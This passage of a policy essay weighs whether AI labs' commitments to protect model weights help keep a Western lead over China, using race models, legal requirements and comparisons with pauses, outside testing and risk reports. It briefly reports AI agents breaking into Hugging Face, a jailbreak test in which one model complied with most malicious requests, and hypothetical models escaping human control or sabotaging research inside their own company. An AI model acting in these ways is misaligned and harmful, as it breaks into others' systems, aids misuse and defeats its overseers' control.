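Suppose four equally good Western labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights during the year. The chance that all four keep their weights is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41 percent, so p is 59 percent. The table shows what happens if all four reduce their risk. The six-month lead is within the measured range, but the other inputs are invented for illustration.

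| Risk for each lab with the commitment | Chance that thieves rob at least one lab | Longest delay that pays | Effect of a 10 percent slowdown on the expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 percent | 2.5 months | Gain of 1.0 month |
| 10 percent | 34 percent | 1.9 months | Gain of 0.4 months |
| 15 percent | 48 percent | 1.1 months | Loss of less than 0.1 months |

The same slowdown is clearly worthwhile if security works well and slightly harmful if it works badly. A company that adopts strict rules that slow its work but leaves an easy way in may therefore reduce the lead it wants to protect. If Aschenbrenner's expert is right, private companies probably can't reach 5 percent against a top-priority Chinese operation. That figure is more plausible against routine espionage.

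### How far the numbers can be trusted

The most important assumption is that the lead stays at one month after a theft. That fits spies with lasting access, or a stolen model that can do AI research, but after a single theft of a current model the lead would grow back within about five months. Averaged over a year, the lead would then shrink by about one month instead of five, and the longest worthwhile delay in the table's best case would drop from 2.5 months to about half a month. For today's models, a long pause is worthwhile only to stop spies who would otherwise keep their access.

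The limit also depends on whether a company keeps following the slower rules after a theft. If it does, the rules continue to delay its work. Counting the full delay, as the simpler formula does, lowers the limit from 2.5 to 2.0 months in the best case and from 1.1 to 0.6 months in the worst.

The thefts might not be independent either, because the labs use much of the same software and one undiscovered flaw could let the same attackers into all of them. In the extreme case, where thieves get into either every lab or none, the joint risk falls only from 20 to 5 percent and the longest worthwhile delay is about 0.8 months.

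If one lab is well ahead of the others, the Western lead depends mostly on protecting that lab. Stealing from a lab three months behind it would give a Chinese developer less. The four equally advanced labs in the example are the hardest case to protect, because a thief who gets into any of them gets the best model available.

### The least secure lab

If only one of the four labs makes the commitment and reduces its risk of theft to 5 percent, the chance that thieves rob at least one lab falls from 59 to 51 percent, and the expected Western lead grows by only about 0.4 months. If the work slows that lab by 10 percent for a year, it falls 1.2 months behind its Western competitors, even though they share the small benefit. The delay doesn't reduce the Western lead, because the other three labs continue at full speed.

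Ladish and Aschenbrenner both describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company saves money and time by leaving the effort to others. Ladish expects that some companies will not do everything they can, even if a few do. In the example, if three labs reduce their risk to 5 percent and the fourth stays at 20 percent, the joint risk is 31 percent, compared with 19 percent if all four reach 5 percent. If thieves who give up on the first three labs concentrate on the fourth and double its risk to 40 percent, the joint risk rises to 49 percent and most of the benefit is lost.

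Ladish recounts how Chinese hackers stole plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. AI labs also depend on outside organizations, including cloud providers, chip suppliers and testers, and the weak point may be one of these rather than a lab.

Improving security at one lab adds more to the expected lead when other labs have already improved theirs. In the example, the first lab to do so adds about 0.4 months, while the last of the four adds more than 0.6. This favours a shared commitment over separate ones. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which could provide the common rules, but their involvement doesn't commit their companies to anything. Governments could also encourage participation. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper electricity or exemptions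 from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. Arnold wants the state to share the cost of securing the riskiest models and set rules for them, which would bind reluctant companies too.

The commitment's success depends less on Chinese developers than on Western labs. Chinese participation would help, because the West would lose none of its lead if Chinese developers slowed down at the same time. But security can increase the lead without their participation, as the table shows, whereas a single careless Western lab can cancel most of the gain. A promise by DeepSeek to test its models more carefully would also do nothing to stop Chinese intelligence from breaking into OpenAI. A company that wants to make its security promise conditional would therefore do better to tie it to what its Western competitors do than to what Chinese developers promise.

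## Whether a wider lead slows the race or speeds it up

The months of lead that security saves make AI development safer only if the leader uses them well and the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks. Supporters of the fourth premise expect that a leader with time to spare will test its models properly, put more computing power into safety research, and negotiate with the country behind it. A leader whose rival is close can't do much of this without risking its lead.

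Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese labs would make safety work by companies and governments harder and less likely. Companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead, because the United States would then have more influence.

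Its evidence is about the safety practices of Chinese labs. In 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In a CAISI test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, but they aren't evidence that a close race is the reason. The Chinese labs were behind the whole time. Perhaps being behind makes developers careless, in which case a wider lead could make the Chinese labs more careless.

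### Levin's example

Trevor Levin, who has worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the hopeful view more concrete in an online discussion. He imagined a company or country, X, with a model that can do about 90 percent of the work of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to build a better model and another four to build a superintelligent one, which would far surpass people at almost everything. X is unsure of these times and thinks each step could take two to eight months.

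Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power. Levin assumes that each step would therefore take Y five times as long, so even with X's current model, Y would need 20 months per step. But X can only guess at Y's progress from outside. It thinks a step could take Y anywhere from five to 80 months, so it fears that Y could have superintelligence in as little as five months.

If X keeps its weights secure, Y first has to build a similar model itself. Levin expects this to take 18 months, with a likely range of 12 to 24. X can therefore count on at least 17 months, the 12 plus the five from before.

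Levin seems to have made a slip here, because five months is the shortest time for one step and Y needs two. If both steps went equally fast, the minimum would be ten months. The table shows both versions.

| | Levin's figures | Counting both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time X needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Earliest arrival of Y with X's weights | 5 months | 10 months |
| Earliest arrival of Y without them | 17 months | 22 months |

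The correction makes theft less alarming, but X would still have reason to worry, because its two steps could take 16 months if they went slowly, and Y might then arrive first. Security adds 12 months with or without the correction.

With 17 months, X could give slightly more than half of its computing power to safety work and still expect to finish before Y. It would also have more time to negotiate, to develop ways for each side to check on the other, and to agree on how to share the benefits and the power. With five months, X has nothing to spare and might lose even at full speed.

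The 12 months come from Levin's assumption about how far behind Y is. Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind. With a seven-month lag, X could count on 12 months and spare a third of its computing power, but with a four-month lag it could count on nine months and spare almost none. A larger gap in chips would make theft matter less. If Y had a sixteenth of X's computing power, it would need at least 16 months by Levin's method even with the stolen weights, twice as long as X.

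### Whether security makes winning more valuable

Levin's example leaves the two sides' motives unchanged, but security might change them. If Y can copy whatever X builds, X's lead won't last, so neither side has much reason to rush. If copying is impossible, the winner keeps its advantage and the loser has more to fear.

An online post, *Hot Take*, takes this argument to its extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would pay to train one except as charity. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others, so everyone would race to be first. But *Hot Take* acknowledges that its argument doesn't fit the facts. States can probably steal from the leading labs today, yet investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion.

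Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the same objection in reply to Levin. He thought developers would be much less tempted to sprint if their opponents could catch up almost immediately.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that strong security will come at some point anyway, so the choice is about when to introduce it. In his example, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, mainly for commercial reasons and undeterred by the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately, and the American government secures the company only afterwards. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster too, so the United States races towards AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If the company had been secured earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

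Greenblatt considered whether neglecting security might help by forcing an unprepared company to pause while it built its defences. He doubted that the company would pause, and thought a pause would probably come too early, since in his view the best time to pause is after transformative AI exists.

Habryka did not accept that strong security was coming. He expected that labs would never be able to keep state attackers out without a heroic effort, because protecting weights from them would be unprecedented. If he is right, the choice is between security and no security, and the effect on motives matters more.

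Investors' behaviour supports Greenblatt on companies. A company can earn a lot from a model before a thief catches up, and it may not expect a theft at all. Governments might behave differently, because a government deciding whether to fund a crash programme cares more about how long the advantage would last. Strong security could therefore still encourage a race between states.

### A formal model of the race

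Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provide a way to compare the benefit of a wider lead with the cost of higher stakes. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance by the same amount, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

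e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is small, luck matters a lot, and if m is very large, the better-performing state almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − η if its rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η (eta) is enmity, which can be high because the states are bitter rivals or because losing would badly damage their security. When η is at its maximum of 1, a state considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

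The solution is simplest when both states know each other's capability and the race is as decisive as possible. If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, the leader wins with a safety level of Δ/η, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as η. The chance of disaster is therefore

1 − Δ/η,

or zero once the gap reaches η. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety and would think the risk worth taking. The table shows the risk for some illustrative values.

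| Leader's advantage | Risk with enmity of 0.5 | Risk with enmity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 percent | 89 percent |
| 0.3 | 40 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.6 | 0 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.9 | 0 percent | 0 percent |

A wider gap makes the race safer, while greater enmity makes it more dangerous. Security could increase both, so its effect on risk depends on which grows by the larger proportion. For example, security might raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 by making defeat more permanent. If it also tripled the gap from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk would fall from 80 to 67 percent. If it widened the gap only to 0.15, the risk would rise to 83 percent.

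By this reasoning, the objection about motives is strongest when security adds little to the lead, as when it prevents a single theft of a current model. It is weaker when security stops a rival that would otherwise copy each new model, or when the two countries are already so hostile that they can't become much more so.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause one too, and find them more dangerous because each state benefits less from its own caution. This version probably fits AI better, since a developer that never takes the lead could still train or release a dangerous model. Western security would help prevent that only by keeping the strongest models out of that developer's hands.

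The model also takes the gap as given and leaves out espionage. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a laggard that can catch up over time, and shows how a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it will gamble on a version it doesn't yet know how to make safe. In that case, catching up lowers the risk.

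China may be this second kind of laggard, with capable developers a few months behind and a government that distrusts the United States. If so, a slightly wider lead could increase the danger by making China more desperate without persuading it to give up. A much wider lead might discourage it. Some experimental evidence also suggests that laggards take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. But people playing a game are a weak guide to what a government would do.

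### What a rival can't see

Habryka's main objection was that security could leave each side unsure how advanced the other is. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, both will speed up as a precaution. Each will then notice the other's extra effort and speed up again. Habryka compared this to nuclear weapons, where knowing how many the other side has can calm both sides. He guessed it might be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

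Levin replied that stealing a model gives a country the model itself, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give it any warheads. A stolen model can also help build the next one, while extra warheads do little to help build more.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how damaging such guesses can be. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

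In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous depends on how much luck affects the outcome. When luck matters a lot, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities, because those far behind see that they can't win and stop cutting corners. Secrecy is safer in a very decisive race, where luck matters little, because states that discover they are almost level will sacrifice a lot of safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as they near the end. If that is true of AI, hiding capabilities would do more harm now than in the final stage.

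But a company can protect its weights without hiding what its models can do. Anyone can already test the models that American companies sell, and Chinese intelligence can learn a good deal from the results. One participant in the discussion with Levin suggested giving rivals limited access to a model over the internet so that they could test it but not copy it. Habryka thought this would help if it could be made trustworthy, but he thought it would be very hard for a rival to tell whether it was seeing the best model or a deliberately weakened one. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, which are also the ones it most needs to protect.

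### Sabotage instead of theft

A country that can't steal a dangerous model might try to stop its rival from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state's bid for dominance through AI to provoke preventive sabotage by its rivals. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

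Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. If they are right, a lead is more provocative when China can't steal it. As long as Chinese spies can copy each new model, Beijing has less reason to attack the data centre where it was trained.

Security also makes some kinds of sabotage harder, because attackers who can't get into a network to copy a file will also struggle to corrupt one. This may not make the situation more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Strong security reduces both abilities, and a government that has lost its quieter options might ignore the threat or consider a physical attack.

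Critics doubt that the standoff would work even without this problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the main decision-makers on both sides would already have to believe in it, and that threats of sabotage could escalate towards nuclear war, though it adds that a race also raises the risk of escalation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, points out that the standoff assumes states could detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

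Even if sabotage doesn't produce a stable standoff, a frightened government could attempt it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country races to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage, which gives rivals who understand this good reason to feel threatened. A seven-month lead in 2026 models probably doesn't justify the risk of an attack. The danger would grow if China expected the lead to become permanent, which is also when security at American labs would be most valuable.

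### Inspecting a model without copying it

Strong weight security could make it easier for countries to agree to slow down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop.

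In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they avoid an endless race. If the news arrives too slowly, each may keep going because the other wouldn't notice in time that it had stopped, and the race can continue until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

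An agreement would therefore need inspections, which would be less useful if the weights had been stolen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that some agreements would require inspectors to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. If spies had already copied the weights, inspectors could monitor the declared data centre perfectly and still miss copies running elsewhere.

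Scher and Thiergart also describe how one country could test another's model without taking it. A protected part of a chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. This method could overcome Habryka's doubt about weakened models if it also included a check that the tested model is the one in use. However, current chips may not be secure enough to resist a leading state.

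Verification also needs some openness that security teams would resist. Inspectors who count chips or review usage records could be spies, and a company that strictly limits who enters its buildings won't want to admit them. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, but that would let foreigners into some of the most sensitive sites in the country. They list protecting weights among the preparations that must start early, since most of their verification methods need years of development.

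Protected weights could also give the leader something to offer. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept limits on weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States could similarly offer to share advanced AI if China accepted safety rules. China would have little reason to agree if it could steal the same models.

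### Who would spend the lead on safety

None of this helps if the leader keeps going at full speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead can remove some of the pressure to take risks. This follows from the model's assumption that a firm has at least as much reason to continue when its rival is more advanced. But even a firm whose rival has made no progress continues until the risk outweighs the extra profit.

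The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' article give little reason to expect a wider lead to slow the race. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States learned in 1961 that it had ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, but it kept building them and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a rival had started both programmes, but neither slowed when that fear turned out to be exaggerated. Missiles are an imperfect comparison, since a country might want a large stockpile to deter an attack, while an AI developer could keep its lead and still spend more time on testing.

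Levin's X is also a single actor, whereas several American companies share the Western lead. Any one of them that used that lead to work on safety could lose ground to the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts the industry towards speed. Keeping Chinese spies out doesn't change the competition among American companies.

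Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models while it has a significant lead, but a lead over China alone would not trigger that promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, applies to more of the industry but is voluntary. The Associated Press described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which obliges a company to slow down.

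A more useful commitment would bind all the leading Western companies and specify in advance how large a lead triggers it and what they must then do. For example, it could require them to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety research whenever government tests show China more than six months behind. The threshold would be hard to settle, since Washington has not agreed on how large a lead is enough.

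Outsiders would also need to check that the companies kept the promise. Levin pointed out that X and Y had no reliable way to verify a promise to use half their computing power for safety. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors check a data centre's own record of what its chips have done. They note that many such methods would also work for rules within one country, where the government can send inspectors without exposing weights to a foreign state. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as safety research, since one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

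## Security compared with other commitments

A company that makes safety commitments while its Chinese rivals make none has several to choose from, and security isn't the only cheap one. The most defensible commitment under such competition is the one that does best on five tests taken together:

1. How many months it takes off the Western lead.
2. How much good it does if Chinese developers never make a similar promise.
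3. Whether outsiders can check that the company is keeping it.
4. Which dangers it reduces.
5. What side effects it has.

The most important tests here are how much a commitment costs and whether it brings benefits even if rivals don't reciprocate, because these determine whether the objection about China applies. If it doesn't, the other tests help determine whether the commitment is worth making.

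The table applies the tests to six commitments. It assumes that all the leading Western companies make each one.

| Commitment | Cost to the Western lead | Benefit if Chinese developers never reciprocate | Can outsiders check it? | Dangers it reduces | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in security | Low, probably under two months | High against spies with lasting access, modest against a single theft | Partly | Theft; some escapes by models | Secrecy; vetting of staff |
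| Waiting for a security level before training or release | Up to the whole wait | As for investing, but lost if the wait is long | Partly | As for investing | As for investing, plus pressure to deny that a model is dangerous |
| Pausing at a danger threshold | Up to the whole pause | Moderate, and limited by the length of the lead | Poorly | Misbehaving models; misuse | Less careful developers may catch up |
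| Outside testing before release | Under a month per model | Moderate | Well | Misbehaving models; misuse | More people with access to the model |
| Published risk reports | Almost none | Modest and indirect | Well, apart from redactions | Most dangers, indirectly | Clues for rivals |
| Limits on who may use a model | Low, though the company loses revenue | High if the limits hold | Poorly | Misuse; distillation | Harmless users lose access; spies gain a reason to steal |

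### What the alternatives cost

Outside testing probably holds a company back no more than the table suggests, even though it can take weeks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires thorough testing of the most capable models. An appendix gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as a suitable period for most tests. During those weeks, the company can use the model internally and start training the next one. Chinese developers can't distil a model before its release, so a later release also delays their copying.

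For the same reason, a pause may shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause. During a long American pause, Chinese developers would run out of better models to distil and have to rely on their own chips and ideas. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them down, and the pause would not have this effect if American companies stopped training but kept releasing finished models.

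Risk reports need not delay a lab's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months, separately from its model releases. The company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and acknowledge when it considers those risks significant in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A report makes a model safer only if employees, customers or regulators read it and object.

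Limits on who can use a model come closest to matching security, because they could protect more of the lead by hindering distillation. But they are easy to get around. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, because American export rules on AI don't cover such subsidiaries. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. 80,000 Hours cites a larger figure from Anthropic of more than 151 million messages in three months.

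The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries to those of spyware companies, which open offices in new countries when one government restricts their exports. It recommends identifying the owners of every reseller and business customer instead of blocking companies by name. Until somebody does this, weight security is the more dependable of the two commitments, although it protects a smaller part of the lead.

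### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the other policies would score 54 percent. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do.

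Many promises were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Outsiders could see a pause, but a promise to pause is hard to check because the company decides whether the conditions for it have been met.

Security is somewhat easier to check. A company can publish its security staffing and spending, but publishing detailed evidence that its defences work would also help thieves. It can show that evidence privately to a regulator instead. Companies that sign the EU code must tell the EU's AI Office which attackers they are defending against, what measures they have taken, and how closely these follow guidance such as RAND's.

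### Why security might come first

Weights are expensive to produce, so a company has a commercial reason to keep a promise to protect them even when nobody is checking. A pause, by contrast, costs the company revenue for as long as it lasts, so the temptation to end it early grows.

Security also has support in both American parties. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, both sent AI companies questions about their weights in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, members of both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip sales to China. This suggests that both parties worry about China, but it doesn't show that either would vote for strict rules on weights.

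Transparency also has bipartisan support. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator has proposed making AI companies publish their safety protocols (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Security therefore has little political advantage over risk reports, but it probably has a larger one over a pause, which openly slows American companies down.

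The best reason to put security first is that the other commitments cover only the copies of a model that its developer controls, and a thief can escape or remove the safeguards. If all the leading Western labs have a seven-month lead and pause before building a dangerous model, they would not delay the first dangerous Chinese model, but they could keep the world free of such models for up to seven months. If they pause only after building one, and spies copy it, a Chinese developer has a dangerous model immediately.

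In an online discussion about AI security, one participant argued that if the leading lab can't keep critical models from leaking to careless developers, "approximately nothing else matters". Another called this somewhat overstated, though he agreed that security was underrated and plausibly the most important thing to improve next. He suggested that careful developers might reduce the burden of safety enough to compete with careless ones at full speed, even if some AI systems had escaped human control. If the careful developers started with most of the computing power, they might also keep most of the influence.

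By published estimates, American companies have five to 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, or 83 to 94 percent of the two countries' total. If American developers count as careful, then careful developers hold a large majority. But the reply also assumes that attack isn't much easier than defence. Someone with very little computing power could use a stolen model to help make a dangerous pathogen and cause a catastrophe, which careful developers might not be able to prevent even with most of the world's chips.

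### What security leaves undone

Weight security does not stop a customer from tricking a model into helping with a weapon, which Anthropic considered a likelier route to mass misuse than theft. It also does not make a model behave well. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face with no spy involved. Some defences against theft also keep models from escaping, but a model with perfectly secured weights could still sabotage research inside the company that owns it.

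The EU code names four dangers that companies must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model could cause any of them without being stolen. Risk reports and outside tests address more of these dangers than security does, and reports reduce a company's lead over Chinese rivals even less. But security prevents some harm directly, whereas reporting that a company can't keep out Chinese intelligence leaves its weights just as exposed.

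A security promise may also have little or no effect on what a company does, because the commercial interests that make the promise easy to keep might have led the company to protect its weights anyway.

An AI company will tend to buy enough protection against criminals and business rivals but less than its country needs against Chinese intelligence, because it shares the benefit of a longer Western lead with its Western competitors. A commitment to protect model weights improves security when it leads the company to provide some of the missing protection.

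Supporters of security commitments can't fully argue that the same promise is both easy to trust and a large improvement. A promise to keep out criminals is easy to trust because it serves the company, but it adds little. A promise to keep out a determined state would add much more, but the company would have a strong reason to drop it, and Anthropic now recommends that level of protection to the industry rather than promising it. A more modest promise could still get useful work done sooner, because it would give the security team a deadline to cite when it asks for money and staff.

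### What the law already requires

A promise adds less when the law already requires the same thing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets such requirements for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

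The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company these rules cover. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

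Companies must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. If Chinese spies copied a model and a Chinese developer used it for research, the American company would not have to report the theft under this rule, so the public record of thefts may remain incomplete even with the law in force.

Legal enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a strict framework is easier to break than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody knows yet what would count as a violation. A company's other safety policies may not be part of its legal framework. Anthropic, for example, says it will use separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own policy.

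New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revised text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same clause on unreleased weights and the same narrow definition of a reportable theft as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

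The EU's rules go further. The AI Act is binding, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign the code must decide which attackers their security should stop, taking into account what their models can do. The list must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. An appendix lists security measures, such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption and limits on how fast data can leave.

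Signatories to the code may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks, including the risk of theft, to be acceptable. This is close to a gating commitment, but each company defines what counts as acceptable. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. As open-weight models improve, companies can therefore stop applying the rules to their older models, even if the weights of those models remain unpublished.

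None of these rules requires a company to reach SL4 or SL5, so a promise to keep out state spies would still go beyond all three. None specifically covers algorithmic secrets either. A promise to publish a security policy, however, adds almost nothing in California. The laws also reduce what other commitments add, because California already requires summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model and the EU code requires outside evaluation in most cases.

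Federal law could still change this. Keith reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, but the version described in a summary published in November would let stronger state laws stand. The Trump administration had tried to override state laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

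According to a California State Senate press release, the state's law turns voluntary commitments into rules to create a level playing field. A level playing field in weight security could solve the problem of the least secure lab, because no company would lose ground to a competitor that spent less on security. A law doesn't create one if it lets each company choose its own level of protection.

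### Less scrutiny and more power for a few

Better security usually means fewer people see what a company is doing. Anthropic used to promise to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, because some information may be both important for judging risk and too sensitive to circulate widely. The others get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic's policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer people may now be able to do so.

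California and New York also let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. Companies must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. This discourages careless redactions, but readers can't see what a company removed.

One reply is to give vetted evaluators more access as the public gets less. Under the EU code, companies give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies are exempt if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. Evaluators can test the model over the internet, on the company's premises or on hardware the company supplies, so they don't need a copy of the weights. The company may not train on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators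 who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days.

Access to a model without safeguards creates some risk, since a spy would want it too, and the code allows stricter security for that version. These provisions are for models on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may get less outside scrutiny, although it may be more dangerous.

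Anthropic's policy could help with internal models. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the report. Together, the reviewers see every section with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. California's law also bars companies from using contracts or policies to stop staff who manage the most serious risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities.

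Strict access rules also concentrate power. If only a few dozen people can work directly with the best model, they and the executives who choose them gain more control over it. If private companies can't keep out state spies, governments may also want to merge their work into a single national project. Participants in another online discussion disagreed about whether a merger would improve security. A single project would have only one set of systems to check. But if the government merged three labs with 100 employees each and expanded the staff to 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

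Good internal controls can restrict powerful insiders as well as thieves. Anthropic recommends that companies whose models can automate the work of large research teams prevent employees, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules for using those models. It doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so at least one outside body learns something about what happens inside these companies.

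### Researchers from China

A growing share of top AI researchers who studied in China are staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Security rules that treat Chinese-born researchers in America as suspects could persuade some of them to return. Chinese developers would then gain their skills and whatever they remembered from their work in America, which could reduce the West's lead more than a stolen model would.

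There is little public evidence about how AI labs treat these researchers. But when senators asked Amazon about Chinese nationals with access to weights, their question concerned nationality rather than conduct. That focus can create a perception of bias, as it did with the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. When the campaign ended, the department's head of national security acknowledged that it had helped to create a harmful perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently.

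Companies can base their rules on access instead of nationality. The EU code calls for background checks on all employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights. Limits on how fast data can leave a system and rules requiring two people to approve access also apply to everyone. These measures protect against employees nobody would suspect, but they won't remove the pressure to exclude Chinese nationals if Washington makes exclusion a condition of its help.

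### Open weights

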